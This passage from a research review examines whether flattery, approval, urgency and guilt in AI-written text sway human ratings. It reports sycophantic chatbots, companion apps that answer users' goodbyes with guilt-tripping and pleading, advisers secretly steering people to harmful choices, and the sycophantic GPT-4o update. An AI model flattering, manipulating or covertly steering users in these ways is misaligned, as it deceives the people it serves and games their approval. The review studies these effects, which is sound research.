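The experiments also suggest that alarm could make an evaluator rate an answer lower. Students whom the tutor had made sad held it against her ethnic group, and an owner might likewise dislike the answer that frightened her. Her fear would help the answer only if she blamed the lease for it and credited the answer with warning her. But fear of a bad lease may resemble anger in the second experiment and seem relevant to lease advice whatever caused it. An owner who was already frightened, perhaps by a friend's bankruptcy,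 might then be swayed just as easily. These are possibilities to test rather than predictions, because prejudice against a group is very different from a score for a piece of advice.

### When a feeling makes people more careful

The sad students' lower bias fits a theory described by Paolini and colleagues. In this theory, a good mood signals safety, so people think quickly and rely on stereotypes, while a bad mood signals that something may be wrong, so they pay closer attention. In the team's second experiment, quick and superficial thinking helped explain the effects of unrelated happiness and sadness, but only under some conditions.

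If the theory holds for raters, flattery could make them less careful without making them like the answer more. The flattered players in the second animal game may be an example, since they felt calmer but liked the computer no better. A rater in that state might give the same average score as other raters but miss more mistakes.

Besides making people more vigilant, emotion can help them decide. Fisher-Fox, Prestigiacomo and Cyders (2024), in *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, review evidence for and against this. On one influential view, people with damage to a region at the front of the brain make poor decisions partly because they can't use emotional signals to weigh their options, which makes their choices more random. Mildly positive feelings have also improved people's problem solving and mental flexibility, which is evidence against the idea that a good mood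 just makes people careless.

The evidence on the other side mostly concerns intense feelings, which can distract people, make them less selective about the information they use and draw them towards short-term goals. Some people are also much more prone than others to act rashly when they feel strong emotions. Psychologists call this personality trait urgency, but the term does not refer to time pressure. The same alarming sentence might therefore lead one owner to reread her lease and another to reject it immediately. If the two reactions were equally common, an average over many raters could show no effect on accuracy.

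Thinking harder doesn't guarantee a better verdict, either. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which sadness and anger biased people's estimates of how likely sad and angering events were. People who put in more mental effort showed the opposite bias.

Much of this research compares good moods with bad ones rather than calm with arousal. Sadness and alarm are both unpleasant, but sadness involves little arousal and alarm a lot, so the students' extra care when sad may not carry over to a frightened rater. The newer account of emotion and attention holds that arousal favours whatever already has priority for a person. If that is right, the effect of arousal would depend on what the rater is trying to do. Someone whose job is to find mistakes might check an alarming answer more closely than a plain one, while an owner who mainly wants to know whether to sign might go straight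 to the recommendation.

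## Experiments with AI-written flattery, pressure and guilt

Chatbot experiments are closer to the bakery case than those with leaflets and news stories, because people judge the same text or system that has just flattered or pressured them. But most of these experiments vary more than the emotional wording. A chatbot told to please people will both praise them and agree with them, and a rater may reward the agreement for reasons unrelated to her mood.

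### Being told you were right

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments on personal quarrels, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four posts on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged each author to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the author. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the author's behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o told to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

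The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after approval than after disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale (0 to 7 for trust).

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
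| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they had been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Approving replies raised rated quality by 9 to 15% across the experiments, but they reduced participants' willingness to repair the conflict by 28%, 21% and 10%. In the first and third experiments, they also raised trust by 6 to 9% and the likelihood of returning by 13%. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

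For the imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o's own reply as the approving one. They then had GPT-4o rewrite it to reach the opposite conclusion, using the human commenters' arguments but keeping the original style. The two replies therefore made different claims and gave different reasons in roughly the same style. A test of emotional wording would need to vary the style and keep the claims and reasons the same.

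But the first experiment also varied the tone. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the casual, intimate voice of a close friend while keeping the content the same, which gives matched pairs for testing warmth. The friendly voice had no significant effect on rated quality, on the likelihood of returning or on people's view of the quarrel. Its only reliable effect was that approval added less to people's trust in the adviser's integrity when the tone was warm.

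This is the cleanest test of wording in the three experiments, and it found no evidence that a warm tone improves a verdict. But it tested friendliness rather than praise, and opening with "Hey there" does less for a reader's opinion of herself than telling a bakery owner she has a head for business. An experiment with 804 people could also easily miss an effect as small as the 53-to-47 preference in the earlier calculation, and training can amplify a preference that small.

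Approval could have raised the ratings without improving anyone's mood. People who read that they had been right became more convinced of it, which would make the reply seem more accurate. They may have been wrong, but they were responding to the reply's claim. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be why readers felt less need to apologise. If pleasure were the main cause, we might expect approval to matter most when the quarrel was the participant's own. Its effect on rated quality was smallest there, but this is weak evidence because a live chat differs from an imagined quarrel in many other ways.

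In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted the writer less and rated the reply lower, but the reply's approval changed their view of the quarrel just as much. A label that lowers readers' ratings of a reply may therefore do nothing to stop its approval from swaying them.

### A penalty for bluntness

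Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. Their results therefore don't show whether the difference came from a bonus for approval or a penalty for disapproval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary chatbot for comparison. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful.

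People rated the accuracy-first version lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. People also rated it as less respectful than the strongly sycophantic version (3.66 against 4.47), despite its instructions. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one on any of these ratings. With about 50 people per version, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest gain. The ratings may also have had little room to improve, since the ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on a benchmark where a neutral model would score 50%.

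If the same is true of the quarrels, much of the advantage of approving replies could be a penalty for disapproving ones. A developer who collects choices between two answers would see the same pattern of wins whether the winning answer pleased readers or left their mood unchanged while the losing one annoyed them. A plain answer also changes its reader's state, and not always by soothing them.

When a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version finished with 82% correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their results don't show that people preferred wrong answers. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people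 used, although people who used the accuracy-first version added more words.

Each set of instructions changed both how much the chatbot agreed and how it spoke, so Naveed and Fain couldn't tell which change people disliked. This problem is hard to avoid when experimenters simply ask a model to be sycophantic. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The high-sycophancy chatbots scored higher on all three, by about 2.2 standard deviations for agreement, 1.9 for obsequiousness and 0.5 for excitement. A rater who prefers such a chatbot could be responding to any of these three qualities.

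*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tried to separate the components of sycophancy after the fact. Conversations with an ordinary language model reduced polarisation among participants, and a more sycophantic version reduced it much less. Across the tasks, the share of arguments that supported the user's own leaning predicted this difference best, and flattery predicted it worst. This is evidence that sycophancy influences people mainly through what a chatbot argues. But all the components varied together across the tasks, and the study measured people's own positions, not their opinion of the chatbot.

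### When pleasing people costs trust

Agreeing with users does not always make them rely on a chatbot more. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) had 100 people answer three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT and half used a custom version that agreed with whatever they guessed. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. In the ordinary group, 47 people consulted it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 in the sycophantic group. Self-reported trust also fell among users of the sycophantic version and rose among the others.

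To test whether people distrusted the sycophantic version simply because they noticed it was wrong, only half of the participants were shown the correct answers. Distrust also appeared among the other half. Sixteen of them followed the sycophantic version on all three questions, yet 15 of those 16 said its answers were not reliable. Whether people follow a chatbot's answers can therefore be a poor indicator of whether they trust it.

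These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Agreement doesn't help someone who wants to look up a date, but someone who asks about a quarrel may mistake it for insight. Participants in the quarrel experiments often described the approving AI as objective or fair. The custom version in the factual experiment also greatly exaggerated its agreement, which probably made the flattery easier to recognize. The bakery owner's question falls between a factual question and a quarrel, because the lease has terms she can check but the decision also depends on how much risk she is willing to take.

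Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated praise from agreement. They had 224 people chat about self-driving cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. Two of the chatbots praised the user and two stayed neutral and professional. Within each pair, one chatbot shifted towards the user's opinion and the other kept presenting both sides. Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

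| | Keeps presenting both sides | Shifts to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Stays neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Shifting its opinions toward the user's made the praising chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Statistical models suggested that trust followed the same pattern. In University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun explains that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that a chatbot which quietly adapts its opinions may seem authentic. Evaluators would therefore find quiet adaptation harder to notice than flattery. It would also be a poor example of influence through the evaluator's state, since a neutral chatbot that comes to agree with the user may barely change her mood.

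These participants may have perceived little praise. They rated the praising chatbots 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report this difference as significant, but based on their standard errors, it is only about as large as its margin of error. The same instructions produced a clearer difference in a pilot (5.22 against 4.52). If the praise in the main experiment was barely noticeable, we can infer little about open flattery from its weak effects.

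Sun and Wang also measured reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. The score combined participants' reports after the chat of how irritated, angry, annoyed and disturbed they had felt, and how much they had looked for flaws in what the chatbot told them. People felt less reactance towards chatbots that shifted to their opinion (2.09) than towards those that kept presenting both sides (2.75). Praise had no significant effect on reactance. Lower reactance statistically accounted for part of the effect of agreement on how reliable and well informed people thought the chatbot was.

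That is close to influence through the rater's state, although the cause was agreement rather than emotional wording. However, the score combines irritation, which is a mood, with looking for flaws, which a careful rater should do, so some of the extra trust could come from checking less. Participants also reported their feelings and their trust in the same questionnaire, so distrust may have caused some of the irritation.

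### Replies to a goodbye

Guilt and pressure are easier to find in companion apps, where users chat with an AI character that acts as a friend or partner. The apps' makers earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people keep chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell from a fixed list. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

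In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies to farewells (37.4%) were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and the researchers had expected it to be different. With Flourish included, the rate across all 1,200 farewells is 31%. The most common kind of manipulative reply made the user feel that it was too soon to leave. Others implied that the AI would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss.

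The audit shows that deployed chatbots write this kind of text to people who are trying to leave, after only a few messages, but it doesn't show why. The cause could be training on users' reactions, the company's instructions, or, on apps where users create their own characters, what those users wrote.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered each person with one of six replies, assigned at random. The neutral reply wished them a calm and peaceful day. Another was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Participants could then end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. They would get a small bonus for the extra time, but didn't know this when they chose.

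In a later experiment, 1,137 different people read a goodbye followed by one of the same replies, except that the neutral reply was more curt. They then said how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied that way. The table compares the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
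| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting for longer than the neutral one. The hint, which De Freitas and colleagues classify as an appeal to the fear of missing out, was by far the most effective, raising the average from 0.23 messages to 3.60. The pleading reply made people send four times as many messages as the neutral one, but other people who read it were much more inclined to give up the app, so continued chatting doesn't show that people think a reply is good. A developer who trained on message counts would reward pleading, while training on users' ratings would probably discourage it.

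The hint is more troubling in this respect, because it extended conversations without making people more inclined to quit. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply but didn't seem to think worse of the app for it. However, they saw only two lines of someone else's conversation, so they may have felt little of the effect the reply would have on someone in the middle of a chat.

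### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the conversation with Jessie, participants reported how curious, angry, guilty and pleased they had felt when the reply to their goodbye arrived. De Freitas and colleagues estimated how much of the extra chatting each feeling accounted for. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of it, while curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after every manipulative reply, but not why they spent more time chatting.

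Replies that seem designed to make people feel guilty kept them talking, but apparently not through guilt. The researchers had expected this, because people usually feel guilty only in closer relationships than they can form in 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in the same character for months might respond differently.

Anger increases engagement but lowers people's opinion of the app, since a person whom the chatbot has annoyed may write back to tell it off. Whether changing a person's state improves or worsens the chatbot's results therefore depends on which outcome the developer records. We can infer little from the finding about anger as to whether an alarming or pushy answer would get a better score.

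The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,160 people, using only the neutral reply and the hint. Participants who received the hint reported more curiosity, 68 on a 100-point scale compared with 50 to 52 for the neutral reply. Enjoyment was about the same in both groups. The length of the conversation with the chatbot, five or 15 minutes, made no difference. Because participants received one of the two replies at random, this is good evidence that a single sentence from a chatbot can change how a reader feels, provided people remembered the feeling correctly.

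The evidence that curiosity kept participants talking is weaker. They reported their curiosity after they had finished chatting, so some may have inferred it from having sent more messages. The estimated effect through curiosity was also small, at 0.25 to 0.30 messages per person. If the hint's total effect was about as large as in the first experiment (more than three messages), self-reported curiosity accounts for less than a tenth of it.

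People's replies suggest where some of the rest came from. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. They seem to have followed the etiquette of saying goodbye. Everyone who got the hint showed curiosity, often by asking what the chatbot wanted to say. That is also a normal reply to someone who says they have one more thing to tell you. A person can give it without being in any unusual state, just as the bakery owner could reply to "You have to settle this now" by asking why.

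Curiosity isn't an obvious case of rater state either, because it is as much a wish to know something as a mood. An answer that ends by promising one more important point might get a higher score because it made the rater eager for more. The companion experiments make this seem possible, but nobody in them scored the replies for quality.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied both an AI adviser's advice and people's opinion of the adviser. They gave 233 people three imaginary decisions about either money or emotional difficulties, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful option might be buying something that didn't exist or coping by blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser and rated them again. One adviser tried to help. A second had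 the hidden aim of steering people to a harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

Both manipulative advisers led people to switch to a harmful option more often than the neutral adviser did. In the emotional scenarios, people switched in about 42% of cases with either manipulative adviser, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60% of cases with either manipulative adviser. The paper gives two figures for the neutral adviser in those scenarios, 28.3% and 35.8%, both well below 60%.

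Most people still found the manipulative advisers helpful:

| Adviser | Found it helpful, money | Found it helpful, emotional difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

Asking users only whether they found the adviser helpful would have given a developer little warning. In the emotional scenarios, participants rated the adviser with a hidden aim almost exactly as helpful as the honest one. Some participants did become suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who talked to the adviser with a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose adviser also had the tactics. Such comments were rarer in the emotional scenarios.

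The adviser with the list of tactics used what Sabour and colleagues call pleasure induction in 46% of its messages about emotional difficulties and 30% of those about money. Yet it steered people no better than the adviser without the list, and if anything they found it less helpful. With around 40 people in each group, the difference in helpfulness could be chance. The simpler adviser was also free to charm people, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of charm. These results therefore don't show that emotional wording made the bad advice look good. A safer reading is that a fluent adviser can lead people to a bad choice by what it recommends and leaves out, and that they still approve of it whether or not it plays on their feelings.

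Guilt and urgency were rare. The adviser with the tactics tried to make people feel guilty in 5% of its messages about emotional difficulties and 2% of those about money. It used urgency in 3% of its messages about money and hardly ever in those about emotional difficulties.

### Urgent emails

The best available evidence on urgent AI-written text concerns fraud. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write phishing emails, fake workplace messages of the kind criminals use to get people to click on a link. They varied how much each email drew on the reader's own job and colleagues. The participants, 180 working adults in the United States, gave 1,436 ratings of how convincing the emails were, then explained what made the most and least convincing ones seem that way.

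Pressure to act quickly came up in 82 of the 701 usable explanations, 43 times in an email's favour and 39 times against it. One participant said that a warning about delays after 48 hours "got me thinking". Another became suspicious at any sign of pressure and wondered why the matter had to be urgent. By comparison, details about the reader's work counted in an email's favour about twice as often as against it.

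Urgency could still have an effect when the result is an even split, because opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. "You have to settle this now" might make one owner think the adviser takes her problem seriously and remind another of a pushy salesman.

Participants' explanations are also a poor way to detect the influence of urgency. If urgent wording works by making people check less, they may not notice the effect, and so won't mention it when asked what made the email convincing. Those who do mention urgency have considered the deadline as a clue to whether the email is genuine, which is closer to weighing a reason than to feeling rushed. These participants also knew that every email was fake and that missing a deadline had no consequences, so they had little reason to feel pressure.

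The experiment also didn't control which emails were urgent. GPT-4o could add urgency to any email, along with appeals to authority, rewards or anything else, so an urgent email may have differed from a calm one in many ways. Francia and colleagues have good evidence about personal details, because they controlled those, but only suggestive evidence about urgency.

In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 504 people judge whether news texts, many of them AI-written, were real or fake. Judgments made within 34 seconds were right 67% of the time, and slower ones 74%. The researchers didn't rush anyone, so the quick readers may have been less interested or less careful to begin with, or the texts they judged quickly may have been different. The result fits the earlier evidence that hurry weakens checking, but it doesn't show that a text can cause the hurry.

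### What the experimenters asked about feelings

Few of these experimenters asked people how the text had made them feel. Sun and Wang asked about irritation and anger, and De Freitas and colleagues asked about curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment, both after the conversation ended. Cheng and colleagues asked about quality, trust and the quarrel itself, but they list no question about mood. Readers of the phishing emails explained their opinions but did not rate how hurried they felt. These experiments therefore did not test whether urgent AI-written text makes people feel time pressure, which the worry about urgency assumes.

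None of these experiments shows that emotional wording earned an AI answer a better quality rating by changing the reader's state. The experiment with replies rewritten in a friend's voice and the one with replies to a goodbye both varied only the wording. The first collected quality ratings but no reports of feeling. In the second, the people who reported their feelings did not rate the quality of the reply.

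## What votes and ratings from deployed chatbots show

Companies that run chatbots collect far more votes and ratings than any laboratory, from people who asked their own questions and care about the answers. But the companies seldom control how those answers are worded and rarely ask users how they feel before they vote, so the records are better evidence of what users approve of than of why they approve.

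### Tone in Arena's votes

In 2025 Arena's operators, who then called the site LMArena, began to estimate how much an answer's tone sways voters. According to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a Google model read each conversation and gave the chatbot's replies one of five labels, from very negative to very positive. Its instructions told it to ignore the user's messages and any cheerfulness or gloom in the subject itself. The operators also counted emojis, then added both features to the regression behind the leaderboard. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had already done this for length and formatting. The adjusted formula is

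$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_k z_k\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the model that wrote each answer, each $z$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that feature influences votes. For length, $z$ is the difference divided by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) give a $z$ of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer or more cheerful than its rival's, the $\gamma$ terms account for those wins and its $\beta$ falls.

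After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. LMArena estimated these coefficients, among others:

| Feature | Coefficient $\gamma$ |
|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
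| Negative tone | −0.0428 |

The coefficient for length is about eight times the one for a very positive tone, so the models that fell may have done so more because their answers were long than because they were cheerful. A positive tone still helped when the operators ran the regression with only tone and emojis. But if cheerful answers tend to be longer, that regression would attribute the effect of length to tone.

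Meta had tuned the experimental Llama model to win this kind of vote. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". This tuning fits the worry that developers who pursue votes will end up with emotional prose, though it doesn't show that the prose won the votes.

The operators also calculated how often answers with one tone beat answers with another:

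| Winning tone | Losing tone | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Negative | 78% |
| Very negative | Negative | 65% |
| Very positive | Neutral | 64% |
| Very negative | Neutral | 54% |

Arena takes this as evidence that people prefer emotional expression, whether positive or negative, to a dry answer. It may also be that any strong wording arouses readers emotionally, and that they then vote for the answer that aroused them. Neither idea easily explains why mildly negative answers lost to neutral ones, though the arousal explanation could still hold if mild irritation in a text doesn't arouse readers.

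LMArena offers a simpler explanation for the success of very negative answers, which is that some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and a harsh reply does what they asked. The label also mixes tone with content. In LMArena's own example of a very negative answer, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that it never was and that the question is nonsense. Voters may prefer this reply because it is correct. Content may instead count against answers with the milder "negative" label, which covers slightly dismissive replies. These might include refusals, which people may vote against because they don't help.

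The win rates also don't account for which model wrote each answer. If the best models happen to be the most cheerful, cheerful answers could win 64% of the time even if voters don't care about tone. The regression corrects for this by estimating each model's strength separately, but a model may also be more cheerful on the questions it answers well. Arena warns about this kind of hidden link between positive tone and quality. Li and colleagues had the same concern about length and hoped to run randomised trials. A trial for tone would show voters versions of the same answer that differ only in tone.

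A voter's general good mood may explain little of Arena's results, since voters compare two answers side by side and the mood should affect their view of both about equally. A feeling that the voter attaches to only one answer would still affect the comparison.

### Two more emojis

Arena's voters seem to have been indifferent to emojis once the regression accounted for tone and length, but the number of emojis closely tracked ratings in a setting where emojis were the whole answer. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which eight AI systems had to express the emotion in a sentence using one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every system's emojis for the same 290 Bangla sentences on a five-point scale. Across the eight systems, the average rating had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the average number of emojis used.

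Each additional emoji was associated with a rating about 0.16 points higher. The best and worst systems were 0.34 points apart, roughly the difference associated with two emojis. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only answers to the same sentence with equal numbers of emojis, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a correlation of 0.12), and the sixth-ranked system moved to first.

These results don't show that the extra emojis put raters in a better mood, because nobody measured mood. Raters might have preferred five emojis to two because five can better express a mixed emotion. There is some evidence against this explanation, since a simple program was no better at working out a sentence's emotion from the preferred systems' emojis than from the other systems' emojis.

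The raters also differed widely, with an extra emoji worth 0.33 points to one, 0.09 to another and nothing to the third. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three as a sample from a larger population of possible raters, they found no significant difference between any of the systems. They estimate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that with only three, no number of sentences would be enough. The correlation of 0.90 may therefore largely reflect one rater's liking for emojis. The result also comes from a single language and a task that asked for emojis, which limits how far it applies to a chatbot that adds them to lease advice.

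### The GPT-4o update

Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, its automated tests generally looked good. It also ran a trial that recorded users' thumbs up and down, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the trial preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

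The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it found the new version too prone to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But according to three employees, the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

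The release finished on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The trial users liked the update, but many vocal users hated it within days. Flattery may partly explain the difference, since some of the critics were testing the chatbot for it. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot said the idea had potential. Someone trying to catch the chatbot out is unlikely to feel flattered by that reply, whereas the bakery owner might. But people who complain in public are also a small and unusual group, and their complaints don't show that most users disliked the update or that anyone changed their mind.

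The trial does not show that users liked the flattery either, because it compared whole versions of the model, and the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the trial data looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

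Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Whether users come back the next day is a longer-term measure than a thumbs up, but it had also favoured the sycophantic version. In the quarrel experiments, approval from the AI also made people more inclined to return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that when OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model, in August 2025, some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. These users had presumably had months to judge the older model.

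### Ratings before and after people act

A user who approves of advice when she reads it may change her mind after following it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential to disempower the user. A conversation could disempower the user by encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgments on the user's behalf, or taking over personal decisions, for example by writing a break-up message for the user to send.

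To study approval, the researchers applied the same classification to a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Overall, 79.8% of those ratings were thumbs up. The table combines these results with the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential, all conversations | Approval where there was moderate or severe potential | Approval where it seemed to have happened |
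|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

This looks like a reversal over time, which would matter because feelings fade faster than reasons. If the bakery owner gave an answer a thumbs up because its advice was sound, she should still approve of it next week, but her approval might drop once she has calmed down if the answer had hurried or flattered her into it.

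But users who act on advice also find out how it went. Suppose the answer urged the owner to send the landlord a blunt letter, and the landlord then withdrew his offer. She would think worse of the answer even if she had been calm when she first approved of it. To tell whether her opinion changed because a feeling faded or because she got bad news, researchers would have to ask her to judge the answer again after a planned delay, before she learns anything new about the advice.

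The data also don't track the same user across ratings. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, each with one rating. Their classifier identified users who had acted against their own values by what they wrote, such as "I regretted it instantly". People who write that will tend to click thumbs down, so the low approval partly reflects how the researchers selected these cases. Actions that users seemed to regret were also rare, appearing in 0.018% of conversations in the December sample (about 270 of 1.5 million), and the classifier found no distorted value judgments that had clearly taken effect.

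The same problem affects the exception in the table. Users who had adopted a false belief were identified by remarks like "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that will tend to click thumbs up. The exception still matters because many of these users went on to act on their beliefs, for instance by ending relationships, and most showed no regret. As with the department store's compliments, people won't necessarily change their judgment once the feeling fades.

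Approval in the moment is also hard to interpret, because users may have approved of the chatbot for doing as they asked. Most users in these conversations asked for what they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?". When the chatbot encouraged false beliefs, it most often did so through sycophantic validation, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", which could well excite a reader. But the researchers classified what the text did and did not measure how it made users feel.

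Some users were in an altered state before the chatbot said anything. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and vulnerable users were more likely to have potentially disempowering conversations. If people in distress are more grateful for any reply, these conversations would get high ratings even if the replies didn't affect the users' moods.

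A user's state can also change the answer. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 18% of the guidance conversations in which users pushed back against Claude, compared with 9% of the others. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships, a quarter of which contained sycophancy. If an annoyed user argues until the chatbot gives in, the annoyance and the flattering answer will appear together in the records, even though the annoyance came first.

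Timing could also account for some of the higher approval. The share of ratings that were thumbs up rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and potentially disempowering conversations became more common over roughly the same period. A disproportionate share of these conversations therefore came from months when users rated every kind of conversation more highly. Sharma and colleagues compared their ratings with the average for the whole period, which makes them look better by up to about four percentage points. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so a shift in what people were discussing is a less likely explanation.

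Training does not necessarily favour the replies that users rate more highly. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. This barely changed how common disempowering replies were, so the reward model didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for them, but it didn't counteract it either.

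Some of the replies the reward model scored are nearly matched versions of each other. In one example, a tired user who hasn't had lunch and has a report due at five o'clock asks the chatbot to decide what to do. Both replies recommend eating and then going back to work. One begins, "Stop the report. Go eat something immediately." The other explains why food would help, says that the user knows the situation best, and ends with a question. The reward model scored the commanding version at 0.838 and the gentler one at −0.139. Sharma and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such wording scores higher, and the replies differ in more than urgency.

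### Comfort and agreement

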